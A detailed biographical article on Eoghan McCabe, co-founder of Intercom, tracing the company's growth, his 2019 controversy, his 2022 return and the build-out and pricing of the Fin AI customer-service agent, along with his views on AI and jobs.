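# Eoghan McCabe: co-founder of Intercom and chief executive of Fin

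## Early work in Dublin and the first term at Intercom, to 2020

Eoghan McCabe, born in Dublin in 1984, is an Irish software entrepreneur who co-founded the customer-messaging company Intercom in 2011. He is now chief executive of the company, which took the name Fin in 2026. The Irish Examiner's *Who is Eoghan McCabe?* describes its sale to the American software group Salesforce in 2026 as the biggest technology sale in Irish history. Before the sale, McCabe had returned to the slowing company after two years away and rebuilt it around an AI agent.

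Customer-messaging software lets a business talk to the people who use its website or app. The business puts a small chat window in a corner of the screen, a visitor types a question, and an employee answers. The business can also start the exchange, for instance by messaging people who signed up and never came back. As Clancy (2016) pointed out in *Founders of Slack, Stripe Back Startup Intercom*, Intercom handled both help-desk queries and marketing, so it competed with support specialists such as Zendesk and marketing firms such as Mailchimp.

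Intercom sold its product as software as a service (SaaS), which customers subscribe to and use over the internet. SaaS companies usually measure themselves by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions and other repeating charges in force at a given moment. A firm with 100 customers who each pay $50 a month has an ARR of $60,000, regardless of how much it has collected so far that year. Many also use per-seat pricing, which charges a customer for each employee who uses the software, so a support team pays more as it grows and less as it shrinks. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes Intercom as a per-seat business that later added usage charges for AI.

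### Trinity, Contrast and Exceptional

McCabe built his first website in 1996 and launched an internet portal for his home town in 2000, according to Intercom's biography of him, *Eoghan McCabe*. He then studied computer science at Trinity College Dublin and graduated in 2006, according to *Intercom*, a profile for the Trinity alumni magazine (Hourican, 2021). His model at the time was 37signals, the American company behind the project-management tool Basecamp, and he went page by page through its book on making software.

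After leaving college, McCabe set up a software firm under his own name. Its first product, FoldSpy, gathered data on website visitors to help site owners place advertisements better, and he sold it in 2007. That year Paul Campbell and David Rice joined him, and the firm later became Contrast, a design consultancy. Contrast designed and built products for clients such as the start-up Smartling and the bank Wells Fargo. It also tried out its own ideas, including Qwitter, which showed Twitter users which accounts had stopped following them.

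The Dublin software scene was then very small. Ciaran Lee, later a co-founder of Intercom, told Hourican that meetings drew ten or twenty people to a rented hotel room for a talk and a few beers. At 23 McCabe joined Paddy's Valley, a trip to Silicon Valley that Irish founders, engineers and bloggers organised for themselves, according to The Currency's *Inside Intercom*. McCabe met Des Traynor, then a doctoral student at Maynooth University, at a coffee morning in Dublin. Both men wrote blogs, and *Straddling Silicon Valley and the Silicon Docks* (Doolin, 2017) traces their partnership to their blogging. Traynor joined Contrast, followed by Lee and David Barrett, a friend of Traynor's from Maynooth. Lee had also been at Trinity, studying computer engineering, but had not known McCabe there.

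The same group worked on Exceptional, a subscription tool that showed programmers when and why their web applications failed. Accounts differ on who bought it and when. According to the author note attached to *A note from Eoghan McCabe* (McCabe, 2022), the American hosting company Rackspace acquired Exceptional in 2011. But Rackspace (2013) announced the purchase on 28 March 2013. The seller was Exceptional Cloud Services, whose chief executive was Jonathan Siegel, and the deal included two other products, Airbrake and Redis To Go.

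Croak explained in *Airbrake Acquired By Exceptional* that the software consultancy thoughtbot sold Airbrake to a new team at Exceptional, with Siegel as chief strategic officer. That sale seems to date from late 2011. So the founders probably sold Exceptional itself to a group around Siegel in 2011, and that group probably sold the enlarged company to Rackspace two years later. McCabe's company biography fits this reading, since it separates the sale of the company from "its eventual acquisition by Rackspace". The author biography on AbeBooks' *Eoghan McCabe* also fits, since it dates the sale to 2011 and names no buyer.

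Unlike the other accounts, the analysts Kolada and Poon's *Rackspace adds error monitoring with Exceptional buy* names Siegel as Exceptional's founder and 2010 as its founding year, perhaps because they were describing the later owner rather than the original Dublin product. Neither sale price is public. The Irish Times' *Serial entrepreneur's expanding his tech success from base in the Valley*, a profile of McCabe at 31, mentions only rumours that the sum was significant.

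### From a chat bubble to a company

Intercom came out of a problem at Exceptional. The error tracker had thousands of users but, according to Doolin, its makers had no way to talk to them. They added a small chat bubble to the application, and the bubble soon outgrew the error tracker. McCabe described the complaint more broadly in *Intercom Hits $1 Billion-Plus Valuation With Backing of Kleiner Perkins' Mary Meeker*, an interview with McBride (2018). He said he wanted to fight "transactional spamming", meaning emails that open with "Dear Valued Customer" and come from an address that doesn't accept replies.

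McCabe gave the most exact timeline in Gun.io's *Interview with Eoghan McCabe, Chairman and Co-founder of Intercom* (2020). He worked on the idea for Intercom in December 2010 and pitched it to the other founders a couple of weeks later. The team wrote its first code in the first days of January 2011, people were using the product by March or April, and it launched publicly that summer. A later interview with The Currency (2023) dates the first code to 2010, which may refer to the bubble inside Exceptional. The founders incorporated the company on 15 August 2011.

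McCabe borrowed €2,200 to fly to San Francisco, and he raised about $1 million there and elsewhere from Irish and American private investors and a group in Tokyo he met on a Skype call. To keep his co-founders going in the meantime, he told them the company could be worth $50 million within two or three years, the biggest number he could think of. The first few dozen customers were friends, acquaintances and old consulting clients, and McCabe concluded from this that a founder who has no potential users to phone is working on the wrong product. Intercom charged those customers nothing for a year, and its early price was about $50 a month.

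The four founders divided the work. McCabe was chief executive and, in his own words, "the product person". Product and engineering reported to him for the first six years, and he worked on the small details of design as well as deciding what to build. Traynor wrote articles, often about how to develop products, that brought in young companies at little cost, and he went on to run strategy and marketing. Lee was chief technology officer until he left in 2021. Barrett worked as an engineer and held a senior engineering post in 2017.

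McCabe moved to San Francisco, where Intercom made its headquarters, but research and development stayed in Dublin. He told Gun.io that the company kept it there because it could hire engineers who would have been much harder to recruit in California. Tech.eu reported in 2018 that the Dublin office still developed most of the product. After President Trump banned travel to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries in January 2017, McCabe condemned the ban on the company blog, and Intercom offered to pay €5,000 in legal fees for each of at least 50 Muslim technology workers who were considering a move to Dublin.

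### Money, customers and growth

McCabe recalled that revenue reached $1 million a year about two years after the start, $5 million one year after that, and $20 million the following year. He told Gun.io that Intercom went from $1 million to $50 million in three years, and that the only earlier company the founders could find that had done the same was Salesforce, Intercom's eventual buyer. McBride reported that Intercom had announced $50 million of annual revenue under contract in 2017, which gives the $50 million figure some outside support.

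In April 2016 Intercom raised $50 million in a round led by the venture firm Index Ventures. The founders of the payments company Stripe, the workplace-chat company Slack and Basecamp also invested. McCabe would not disclose a valuation. He told Clancy that Intercom would not need more funds, and that it put 85% of its revenue into research and engineering because the product grew without heavy spending on sales.

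Two years later, in March 2018, Intercom raised $125 million in a round led by the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. The round valued the company at $1.275 billion, including the new money, according to Index Ventures' *Intercom announces $125 million Series D round*. Mary Meeker, the Kleiner Perkins partner behind the deal, became a board observer. The valuation was about 25 times the contracted revenue Intercom had announced the year before, though the company declined to give McBride a newer figure. It was about 14 times the turnover Intercom went on to record in the year to January 2019, which was almost $90 million.

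That turnover figure comes from The Irish Times' *McCabe returns to Intercom with big ideas but has to convince staff* (2023), which gives more than $125 million for the following year, a rise of roughly 40%. The same newspaper's report on the 2020 handover, *Intercom names new CEO as it gains Facebook and Amazon as clients*, has revenue passing $150 million at the end of the year. The two figures may well be compatible, because the higher one looks like an annual rate at the year's end and the lower one like the year's actual takings. A subscription company whose annual recurring revenue climbs steadily from $100 million to $150 million over twelve months will bill about $125 million in that time. Intercom was still losing money, with a loss of $27.1 million in the year to January 2020.

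The growth in customers and staff over the same years looked like this:

| Date | Raised to date | Customers | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | $116 million | 10,000 | about 250 | Clancy |
| December 2017 | $116 million | 20,000 | over 350 | Doolin |
| March 2018 | $241 million | over 25,000 | not given | Index Ventures |
| June 2020 | over $240 million | over 30,000 | 600 | The Irish Times |

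### More products, bigger customers and changing prices

By 2018 Intercom was selling to sales, marketing and support teams. In Intercom's *Putting $125M to work for you, our customers* (2018), McCabe argued that a suite built together could connect the work of all three in a way that products from separate vendors could not. He also promised a new version of the messenger and another product that would fit no existing category. He told VentureBeat, for *Kleiner Perkins leads $125 million investment in Intercom, Mary Meeker joins board*, that the most recent growth had come from the sales and marketing tools, so support was not the obvious centre of the business at this point.

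In the same 2018 post, McCabe was skeptical of AI. He wrote that he had studied the subject at college in 2004 and added, "It was overhyped then, and it's overhyped now." He still planned to invest in machine learning. He thought new platforms and richer data gave the technology a chance to be more than a marketing gimmick, and that Intercom had an advantage because its messenger dealt directly with the end customer and its database held detailed records about each one.

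Intercom was also trying to sell to larger companies, which was harder. It was already popular with start-ups. McCabe claimed that 84% of the companies with a chat tool on their site in the latest intake of Y Combinator, an American start-up programme, used Intercom's. Larger buyers signed annual contracts, paid in advance and had specific demands, so Intercom had to decide what to build based less on its founders' intuition and more on what its sales staff heard on calls. McCabe admitted to Gun.io that the company handled the division between self-service customers and sales teams badly for many years, and saw little value from it until shortly before he stepped down.

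Intercom also changed its prices repeatedly, "mostly to great success" in McCabe's account, though some of the changes angered customers. Three years later he told The Currency that he had made "some poor decisions around pricing". He named no particular change in either interview, so it is hard to judge how much business Intercom lost as a result. In 2023 he also said that serving sales, marketing and support together had been too much for a relatively tiny company, and that pursuing big customers had led it to neglect mid-sized ones. He was speaking in hindsight, after returning with a narrower plan, but Intercom's announcements from 2018 show that its product range was as broad as he described.

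### The 2019 allegations

On 9 May 2019 the technology-news site The Information published *Harassment Allegations Against Intercom CEO Sparked Departures*, in which Bernard reported that at least half a dozen employees had left in recent years over allegations that McCabe made unwanted advances toward female staff. The site attributed this to people who had left and to others briefed on the departures. The allegations included a proposition to a young sales employee in 2015, after a night of drinking with colleagues, and unwanted touching of another employee around that time.

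McCabe said he had shown "poor judgement" in the company's early years and had apologised at the time. RTÉ's *Intercom CEO addresses staff following allegations* reported that he was understood to dispute the published version of events. The board said that the human-resources department had already investigated some of the matters and that directors had reviewed them. It then hired an outside expert for a new investigation, which McCabe said he supported.

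Silicon Republic's *Intercom co-founder Eoghan McCabe returns as CEO* (2022) says the review found that the matters had been "handled appropriately", a finding about the company's response, while The Currency says the investigation concluded that McCabe's earlier description of his actions was accurate. The board kept him as chief executive. In 2023 he told The Currency that he had misread a situation and said some awkward things, and that the claim of harassment was false.

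### The handover to Karen Peacock

McCabe had hired Karen Peacock as chief operating officer in 2017 from the financial-software company Intuit, where she ran the small-business division. He told her then that he hoped she would become chief executive. On 18 June 2020 he told staff by email that she would take over on 1 July and that he would become chairman. In the email, which Intercom (2020) published as *Announcing Intercom's new CEO*, he said he had decided at the start of the year to hand over in 2020, because the move to larger customers was complete, a new finance chief was in place and a stock-market listing was in prospect. The pandemic had delayed the change by a few months.

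McCabe later gave more personal reasons for stepping down. He wrote in his 2022 letter to staff that he had been ready for a break, and in 2023 he told The Currency that illness had been the main reason. When he stepped down, he stressed to The Irish Times that the allegations had nothing to do with the decision, but in the 2023 interview he said the experience had been a factor, though a smaller one than his health.

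Peacock took over a company that had recently won Amazon and Facebook as customers. By her account, it had a clear path to profit and planned to go public within a few years. McCabe stayed involved as chairman, advising her on product and marketing strategy.

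## The return as chief executive and the turn to AI, 2020 to 2025

As chairman, McCabe watched Intercom "somewhat from afar" and invested in start-ups, some of them run by former employees. The company did well at first, because 2021 was a boom year for software. The Irish Times reported that its loss shrank to just over $9 million in the year to January 2021, and Intercom said its recurring revenue reached $200 million during the following year. McCabe said in The Currency's *Restarting the start-up* (2023) that the company had planned to list its shares on 15 June 2022 and already had a stock ticker.

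The listing never happened. When companies trimmed their software budgets in 2022, some dropped Intercom, which McCabe said they saw as a "nice general tool" rather than a necessity. He thought Intercom suffered more than other software firms because its purpose was vague. It called its product an "engagement operating system", a term he said no one understood. The company was on course to lose $50 million that year, and in September it cut 49 of its roughly 1,000 jobs.

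### Five quarters of slowing growth

McCabe measures the slowdown by net new ARR, which is the ARR a company gains in a period from new customers and existing ones who spend more, minus the ARR it loses from customers who spend less or leave. For example, a company with $200 million of ARR that gains $12 million and loses $9 million in a quarter has net new ARR of $3 million and ends the quarter at $203 million. ARR stops growing when net new ARR falls to zero and shrinks when it is negative.

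Intercom's net new annual recurring revenue (ARR) fell for five quarters in a row, McCabe said in an August 2025 podcast interview quoted in Product Tapas' *Pod Shots* (2025). Total ARR can still grow while net new ARR falls. A company whose net new ARR runs $15 million, $12 million, $9 million, $6 million and $3 million, for example, adds $45 million over the five quarters, but another $3 million drop would stop its growth. McCabe said Intercom was "about to hit $0 net new ARR" and that he stopped the decline just before it did. Intercom was private and did not have to publish quarterly results, so the claim relies on the company's own account, though the job cuts and the abandoned listing are consistent with it.

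### A plan that came before ChatGPT

McCabe returned as chief executive on 6 October 2022, and Peacock moved to an advisory role. In his letter to staff that day, McCabe wrote that some board members had asked him to come back. The letter did not mention AI. He promised "extreme focus" and said Intercom would make a bet it had never been willing to make, by choosing one market, customer support, and going "head-to-head with Zendesk".

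He explained the choice two years later in *Rebooting Intercom*, a September 2024 interview with First Round Review. The customer-service software market was worth about $30 billion by Intercom's measure, and few companies had built anything new in it for a long time. Support was also one of the things Intercom already did well. Zendesk looked vulnerable because two private-equity firms had agreed in June 2022 to buy it for $10.2 billion, and its chief executive left soon afterwards. McCabe expected the new owners to take fewer risks with technology than he could.

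The second round of job cuts came on 14 November. According to The Irish Times' *Intercom to cut Irish jobs as it reduces global workforce by 13%* (2022), the company blamed itself for hiring faster than its revenue grew. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, almost eight weeks after McCabe's letter and two weeks after the cuts. McCabe had therefore already decided to cut costs and focus on customer service, for reasons that had little to do with the new technology. Some later summaries of his interviews confuse this sequence. Podcasts Distilled's *How Intercom rose from the ashes by betting everything on AI* (2025), for example, places both decisions after ChatGPT's release.

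He also changed Intercom's pricing, which had become a joke on social media. In *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom*, an interview published in June 2023, Traynor told Asplund that Intercom charged partly by the number of users a client had, so a client's bill could grow tenfold after one very good day. When people complained on Twitter, McCabe replied that the pricing was bad and embarrassed him. Intercom simplified the charges and let more customers sign up without speaking to a salesperson. Ciaran Lee came back in March 2023 to rebuild the billing systems.

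Intercom gave up roughly $50 million in revenue in the repricing, according to Podcasts Distilled, or a quarter of the recurring revenue it had reported for early 2022. If net new ARR never turned negative, as McCabe says, Intercom must have spread the loss over a long period or covered it with new business.

### Building Fin

McCabe had called AI overhyped in 2018, but Intercom had employed a machine-learning team for five or six years by the time ChatGPT appeared. The team's earlier product, Resolution Bot, matched a customer's question to an answer that the client had written in advance. It sometimes resolved half of a client's queries, but only if the client put a lot of work into programming it, which wasn't worthwhile for most companies.

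Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, seemed likely to remove that work. The team had already built a chatbot on GPT-3, one of OpenAI's earlier models, and found that it hallucinated, meaning it produced false statements that sounded right. Traynor told Asplund that this matters so much in customer support because the customer doesn't know the reply is wrong, and the business may never learn that the conversation took place.

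ChatGPT ran on a newer model, GPT-3.5. Traynor texted McCabe one weekend to say that the team had built a bot that was "actually amazing". McCabe later said that Intercom had a beta version of Fin, its AI customer-service agent, only six weeks after GPT-3.5 came out, according to the quotations collected on Lenny Distilled's page about the August 2025 interview. (An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries a task through by itself.)

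Customers could not yet rely on that version. Intercom's 2023 post *Customer support just got smarter* says the company couldn't build a suitable bot on GPT-3.5 because the model made things up when it lacked the answer. Jordan Neill, a senior engineering executive, similarly told OpenAI that GPT-3.5 showed "glimpses of magic", but that Intercom shipped Fin only when the more reliable GPT-4 arrived. The six-week version was therefore probably a prototype that showed the idea could work.

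Intercom introduced Fin in March 2023 and kept a waiting list while it worked on the product and the price. It made Fin generally available by 13 June. McCabe calls Fin the world's first AI service agent, but that depends heavily on what counts as an agent, because Resolution Bot and other companies' chatbots already answered customers.

McCabe told The Currency that Intercom put hundreds of people on the project and spent $10 million it had not budgeted. By August 2025 he was saying that it had committed nearly $100 million in cash to AI. He argued that a listed company could not have moved hundreds of people to a new product at a few weeks' notice. Traynor made a similar point in *You can't protect something that's going to die*, an article on the company's website, saying that investors don't like to hear that a firm is giving up revenue to pursue something unproven. He also said that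 managers had to discard their plans and that some staff resisted.

### How Fin answers a question

Suppose a shopper asks an online shoe shop, "Can I send back boots I bought in the sale?" The software first searches the shop's help pages for passages about returns and sale items. A second program, called a re-ranker, puts the most useful passages first. The language model then reads the question and the best passages and drafts an answer. This use of the shop's own pages is the main difference from a general chatbot, which would answer from what it learned in training and might describe another shop's returns policy.

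The software then assesses how reliable the draft is. Traynor described three possible outcomes to Asplund. If the answer looks certain, Fin gives it directly. If it looks probable, Fin presents it as probable and names the article it came from, so the shopper can check. If Fin can't find an answer, it tells the shopper and passes the conversation to an employee. The shop can also write fixed answers to sensitive questions and prevent the language model from answering them.

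At first Fin mostly gave information. Clients then asked for more, and Intercom added the ability to carry out tasks such as refunds.

Intercom also changed the models behind Fin. In 2023 Fin used GPT-4 alongside the cheaper GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Intercom tested versions built on other companies' models. Later, according to the podcast Chain of Thought, it replaced GPT with a customised version of Qwen, a smaller Chinese model, in one summarising task that had cost $250,000 a month. By October 2025 Intercom was training custom models for Fin, as McCabe and Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* (2025).

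The main measure of quality is the resolution rate, the share of queries that Fin settles without a human. The early average was about 25%, according to CEO Assist's *Des Traynor reinventing Intercom*, or 30%, according to Chain of Thought. In September 2024 McCabe reported 48% for Fin and 29% for Zendesk's bot, though Intercom ran that comparison itself. By October 2025 Fin's rate was 65%. Reid attributed most of the rise to the searching, sorting and question-rewriting systems around the language model rather than to better models. The distinction matters commercially because any competitor could rent the same model from OpenAI.

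In October 2023 McCabe told The Currency that Fin could already answer almost half of the questions it received, a figure that doesn't fit this sequence. The description of Reid's talk *How Intercom built 'Fin', a GPT-4 powered chatbot* gives the figure as "up to 50%", so McCabe may have been quoting results from clients for whom Fin worked better.

### Charging for results

Intercom first charged $1.90 for each query Fin resolved and cut the price to $0.99 by June 2023. At the lower price, a client with 10,000 queries in a month pays $4,950 if Fin resolves 5,000 of them, and nothing for the rest, which its own staff must handle. Some clients told McCabe that a resolution by an employee cost them $10 to $15. At that rate, 5,000 resolutions would cost $50,000 to $75,000. Other clients objected to paying almost $2 for each resolution by software.

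In 2023, McCabe defined a resolution as a case in which "we believe" that Fin's answer fixed the problem and the support team didn't have to step in. This is easy to judge when a customer confirms that the answer helped, but harder when the customer leaves without saying so. A wrong answer that the customer believes would also look like a success, which is the danger Traynor saw in hallucinations. Clients therefore had good reason to check a sample of the conversations they were paying for.

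Per-resolution pricing also put Intercom's existing income at risk, because when Fin resolves a client's queries, the client needs fewer employees and so fewer seats. Sacra's *How AI is transforming B2B SaaS* mentions a price of $39 a month per seat. If the client above had 20 seats and halved them, Intercom would lose $390 a month in seat charges and gain $4,950 from Fin. Revenue would rise, but profit might not. A seat costs a software company very little, whereas each resolution in the early days cost Intercom about $1.20, according to TeamDay's *Intercom CEO* (2025). Intercom would therefore lose $1,050 on the 5,000 resolutions.

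McCabe bet that language models would get cheaper, and they did. "The cost is our problem," he said in 2025, arguing that the price should follow the value to the customer. In 2023 he didn't expect Fin to severely threaten income from seats, partly because people ask more questions when they get quick answers, so a client might keep a team of about the same size. But by September 2024 he told First Round Review that companies that bought AI to do the work "won't need seats anymore".

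### Job cuts, rankings and resistance

Accounts differ on how many people left Intercom and why. The page for Lenny's Newsletter's August 2025 interview, *How Intercom rose from the ashes by betting everything on AI*, refers to "firing 40% of staff". Another online summary of the interview says he fired a third of the company. Product Tapas also gives about 40% but attributes it to natural attrition and performance management, not layoffs. McCabe himself said in the interview that "like 40% of the employees turned over", which would include people who resigned and people Intercom replaced.

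The best-documented figure is for layoffs, and it is much lower than 40%. Intercom announced 124 job cuts in November 2022, almost 13% of its staff, including 39 in Ireland. Eurofound, the European Union agency that tracks restructuring, recorded 130. Together with the 49 in September, before McCabe's return, the announced cuts came to about 17% of the original workforce. McCabe told First Round Review that he reduced the company's size by 27%. That figure and the 40% turnover could both be correct if the company replaced some of the people who left, but neither is as well supported by outside sources as the layoffs.

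McCabe also rewrote the company's seven values, which included resilience, open-mindedness and impatience. He described them as "a sharp knife" for cutting out what he thought would not work. Every quarter, managers scored each employee from one to five on their goals and on each value. A formula combined the scores into one number, which Intercom used to rank everyone in a department. McCabe then decided what share of the department would receive the lowest rating, for instance 3% or 5%. Those employees went onto an improvement plan that led fairly quickly to their departure. The highest-ranked employees received raises, bigger bonuses and more shares.

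He offers two results as evidence that this worked. Engineers submitted 41% more pull requests (proposed code changes) in the year after his return than in the year before, though the number of changes is weak evidence of their size or value. In an anonymous survey in mid-2024, only 1% to 2% of answers to each question were negative. By then many people who disliked the changes had left, so the survey is better evidence that the remaining staff agreed with him than that the process was fair to those who had gone.

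The Currency's interviewer had spoken to some of the people Intercom laid off in 2022 and wrote that the cuts "hit them hard". Intercom had closed parts of the business it no longer wanted, so it let go of people who were doing their jobs well. McCabe answered that some employees had joined a company heading for a comfortable stock-market listing and didn't want to work at an intense start-up. He called the changes "a form of tough love".

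The Irish Times traced the unrest to the abrupt departure of Peacock, whom staff liked. In late 2022 the leaders of the company's employee groups for minority staff wrote to the board with concerns about McCabe's reappointment. One concern was his engagement on Twitter with accounts "espousing regressive views on the rights of sexual, gender and racial minorities". Staff also raised the 2019 allegations again.

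The dispute grew in June 2023, when Intercom deleted a Pride month video and took down Pride flags in its Dublin office. It later barred employee groups from holding company-wide events and told staff to keep social and political topics out of company communications. McCabe told staff that he had long supported Pride, that people had misread his activity on Twitter, and that removing the flags had been "hasty". Some employees welcomed the new policies in anonymous posts, but the newspaper found that employees were generally uneasy.

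McCabe has since described part of the resistance as an attempted coup. TeamDay links this to letters to the board, and the employee groups' letter may be one of them. The Irish Times reported that the letter raised concerns, but did not report that its writers tried to remove him. No independent account confirms his claim.

### Fin's growth to the end of 2025

By October 2023, almost 1,000 companies had used Fin in more than a million conversations. McCabe later said that its ARR rose from $1 million to $12 million in its first year, though it is unclear from summaries of the interview when that year began. At $0.99 per resolution, $12 million a year is about 233,000 resolutions a week. Traynor said, probably in the second half of 2025, that the figure was one million a week, which comes to about $51 million a year. Reid also put ARR at over $50 million on the podcast Eye on AI.

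| Date | Reported result for Fin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | almost 1,000 customers | The Currency |
| First year, dates not given | ARR from $1 million to $12 million | Podcasts Distilled |
| August 2025 | ARR growing by more than 300% a year | Podcasts Distilled |
| Probably second half of 2025 | $50 million ARR, over 6,000 customers | CEO Assist |

All these figures come from the company, which uses ARR more loosely than usual. A client that pays per resolution can spend less next month without cancelling, so Fin's ARR is closer to annualized recent revenue than to a total of signed subscriptions.

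The older business recovered too. In June 2025 McCabe said growth in the core software had improved tenfold over eight quarters, according to TBPN Digest's *Intercom's Eoghan McCabe on rebooting a 15-year-old SaaS company* (2025). Growth had been close to zero when he started, so the improvement was less dramatic than it sounds. He credited fairer prices, easier sign-up and above all his own renewed energy, and said he would not still be running Intercom if it sold only ordinary software.

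In the August 2025 interview he forecast that Fin would pass $100 million of ARR in less than three quarters, or by about May 2026. TeamDay's headline presents this as already achieved, but it was still a forecast at the end of 2025. The forecast was plausible. Growth of 300% a year means quadrupling, or doubling every six months, so a product with $50 million of ARR could slow somewhat and still reach $100 million in time.

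## What he has argued about AI, companies and jobs

In August 2025 McCabe told Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast for people who build and run software products, that most established software companies would not survive the move to AI. His advice to their founders goes roughly like this:

1. AI will displace the products that established software companies sell.
2. A company that adds a few AI features and otherwise carries on as before will lose to companies built around AI.
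3. A founder can keep up only by replacing staff, rewriting the culture, changing the prices and working much longer hours.
4. So a founder who won't do all of that should hand over to someone younger who will.

"You don't have a choice," McCabe said, in a quotation collected by Lenny's Newsletter. He argued that companies that "sprinkle a little bit of crappy AI" on their products and keep their old cultures would fail because their new rivals use AI for everything from writing code to drafting job descriptions. He also claimed that people in their twenties run these rivals and work 12 hours a day, 365 days a year. He was probably exaggerating, although he used the word "literally" twice.

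McCabe accepted that many founders of his generation have children and like their stability, and he called his own advice "not that helpful". According to the longer extracts from Lenny's Newsletter, he suggested that founders unwilling to work that hard "hire a kid", become chairperson and mentor the newcomer. His own two years as chairman don't test this idea, because he had handed over to an experienced executive.

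McCabe thinks a company can commit fully to AI without being the first to build every feature. He told The Cognitive Revolution in October 2025 that he would love to give Fin, the AI agent, a talking 3D face, but that customers were still getting used to what it could already do. He was content to let a smaller company build one first. He also wants experienced staff as well as young people. He told Rachitsky that Intercom would be nothing without experienced AI scientists, and by October its AI group had more than 50 people.

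### How far Intercom supports the advice

McCabe's main evidence is Intercom, a single company that survived. To judge his advice, a founder would need to know how many companies went through the same upheaval and failed, and how many changed slowly and did fine. McCabe offered one comparison, placing Intercom's overall growth in the 15th percentile of more than 120 listed business-software companies, presumably counting from the top, according to a summary by Lenny's Newsletter. That would mean about 18 of those companies were growing at least as fast, but he didn't say whether any of them had replaced 40% of their staff.

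Intercom also started with advantages that many software companies lack. It had employed a machine-learning team for years, and its customers already used it to exchange written messages, which suited language models. McCabe mentioned its 30,000 paying customers and billions of data points. Intercom was also lucky in its timing, because models at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, were already intelligent enough for a large part of customer service, as its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, told The Cognitive Revolution. A company whose customers needed AI to do harder work could have made the same bet that year and had little to sell.

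It is also hard to tell which of McCabe's changes caused the recovery, because Intercom narrowed its strategy, cut jobs, changed its prices and launched Fin so close together. TBPN Digest describes a recovery in two phases, in which simpler pricing and easier sign-up revived the older software before AI opened a new market. If so, part of the recovery came from ordinary changes that would have made sense without AI.

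He has also changed his emphasis on who started the AI work. In 2023 he told Asplund that he didn't want to oversell his own importance, because Intercom's AI work "started from the bottom-up". In 2025 he said that greatness comes from a chief executive who makes brave decisions and owns the results. Both accounts can be true, since McCabe decided to put the company's money behind the first bot, but he needed engineers who could build it.

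McCabe also has a commercial interest in his advice, since an executive who believes that half-measures are fatal is more likely to buy an AI agent such as Fin. He understands the value of a dramatic story, too. Asked about the Swedish payments company Klarna, which had announced striking results from its customer-service AI, he said he likes "marketing moments" and suspected that Klarna had produced one. Still, Intercom had already put a great deal of its own money into AI, so he had at least followed his own advice.

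His best answer to these objections is a milder version of the argument. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested that established companies probably have enough time to copy the best new ideas, McCabe partly agreed. He said bugs on his iPhone annoyed him constantly, but he wouldn't switch soon because he used so many other Apple products. He said Salesforce was similarly protected by multi-year contracts and slow-moving customers, and he thought it would "probably catch up". He remained pessimistic about older companies in any market where a newcomer already had momentum, because he thought building AI takes a different culture and different people.

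This is much less drastic than what he had told Rachitsky two months before, and more convincing. It also fits his June 2025 argument, reported by TBPN Digest, that taking a company from $100 million of revenue to $300 million can be easier than taking a new one from nothing to $10 million, which suggests that existing customers are worth a lot. His advice therefore suits a stalled, mid-sized company whose customers can leave easily, which fairly describes Intercom in 2022, much better than it suits a company whose customers are locked in.

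### How quickly he expects work to change

McCabe sounded calmer in front of a general audience. In December 2025 the British podcast Triggernometry released an interview with him by its hosts, Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster, at Intercom's San Francisco office. They probably recorded it in late October, since the podcast was collecting readers' questions for him by the end of that month.

According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), McCabe said people in San Francisco saw only a low probability that AI would suddenly become able to do 90% of knowledge work. He guessed 2 or 3% and added, "I don't know." He thought AI would more likely take 10 to 15 years to spread through the economy, until about 2035 to 2040.

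He based this partly on Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had good working demonstrations in 2015, and McCabe expected it to need another ten years before it operated confidently in Dublin or London. Drivers would then have had about 20 years to find other work. But some office work could change as fast as his own company's product, Fin, has spread. Intercom had a prototype six weeks after ChatGPT appeared and about 7,000 customers for it within three years. A driverless taxi can kill someone, and each new city needs a fleet of cars, whereas a business can add a software agent like Fin to its website without buying any machinery.

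McCabe also cited a then-new study in which AI could do only 3% of freelance work. "It's pretty useless still," he said. The result applied to the systems of autumn 2025, and AI has since improved so much that the result is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

McCabe's estimate of 10 to 15 years is for how long people will take to adopt AI. AI could become able to do most office work well before companies reorganise around it. His guess of 2 to 3% covers only an overnight jump in AI's ability, and steady progress over a few years might bring AI to the same point.

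### Customer-service jobs

McCabe told Triggernometry that Fin's customers had "for the most part" not let staff go, and that they used Fin for questions their employees had no time to answer. He similarly told Asplund in 2023 that Intercom was "not going to replace humans" and that large support teams would teach the bots and handle what the bots couldn't. The episode notes for This Week in Startups' *Great Builders & Success First with Intercom’s Eoghan McCabe* describe near-total replacement of human agents as the ultimate aim, but that is the show's summary and may not be how he put it.

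He explained his reasoning most fully to The Cognitive Revolution. He said that when answers become cheap, companies provide more of them, for instance by starting to support users on free plans. Reid added that support teams typically have about 30% less capacity than they want, so if Fin takes over 30% of the workload, the team goes from overwhelmed to roughly coping, and nobody has to leave.

McCabe also argued that even if Fin resolved over 90% of queries, people would keep much of the work, which he estimated at 20 to 40%, because the remaining queries would be the hardest. For example, a shop might get 100 queries, of which 95 take an employee four minutes each and five take half an hour each. If Fin resolved the 95 easy ones, employees would still have 150 of the original 530 minutes of work, or 28%.

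That remainder is substantial, but less reassuring than McCabe made it sound. In this example, the number of queries would have to grow about three and a half times to keep the same number of people busy. Cheaper service may well increase demand, but he gave no evidence that demand would grow that much.

Jobs can also disappear without layoffs. Reid said Intercom had expected its own support team to grow by 25% in Fin's first year, but the team didn't grow at all. For a team of 100, that would mean 25 jobs were never created, and none of them would appear in a count of redundancies. McCabe acknowledged this effect and expected slower hiring to be the first disruption.

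Reid said outside contractors were an exception. Many businesses pay them to answer simple questions, and he said those businesses "very frequently" drop them as soon as they deploy Fin. McCabe's statement to Triggernometry can therefore be accurate about his customers' own employees but not cover contractors who lose work because of Fin. Reid also warned that finance chiefs might demand cuts in a recession.

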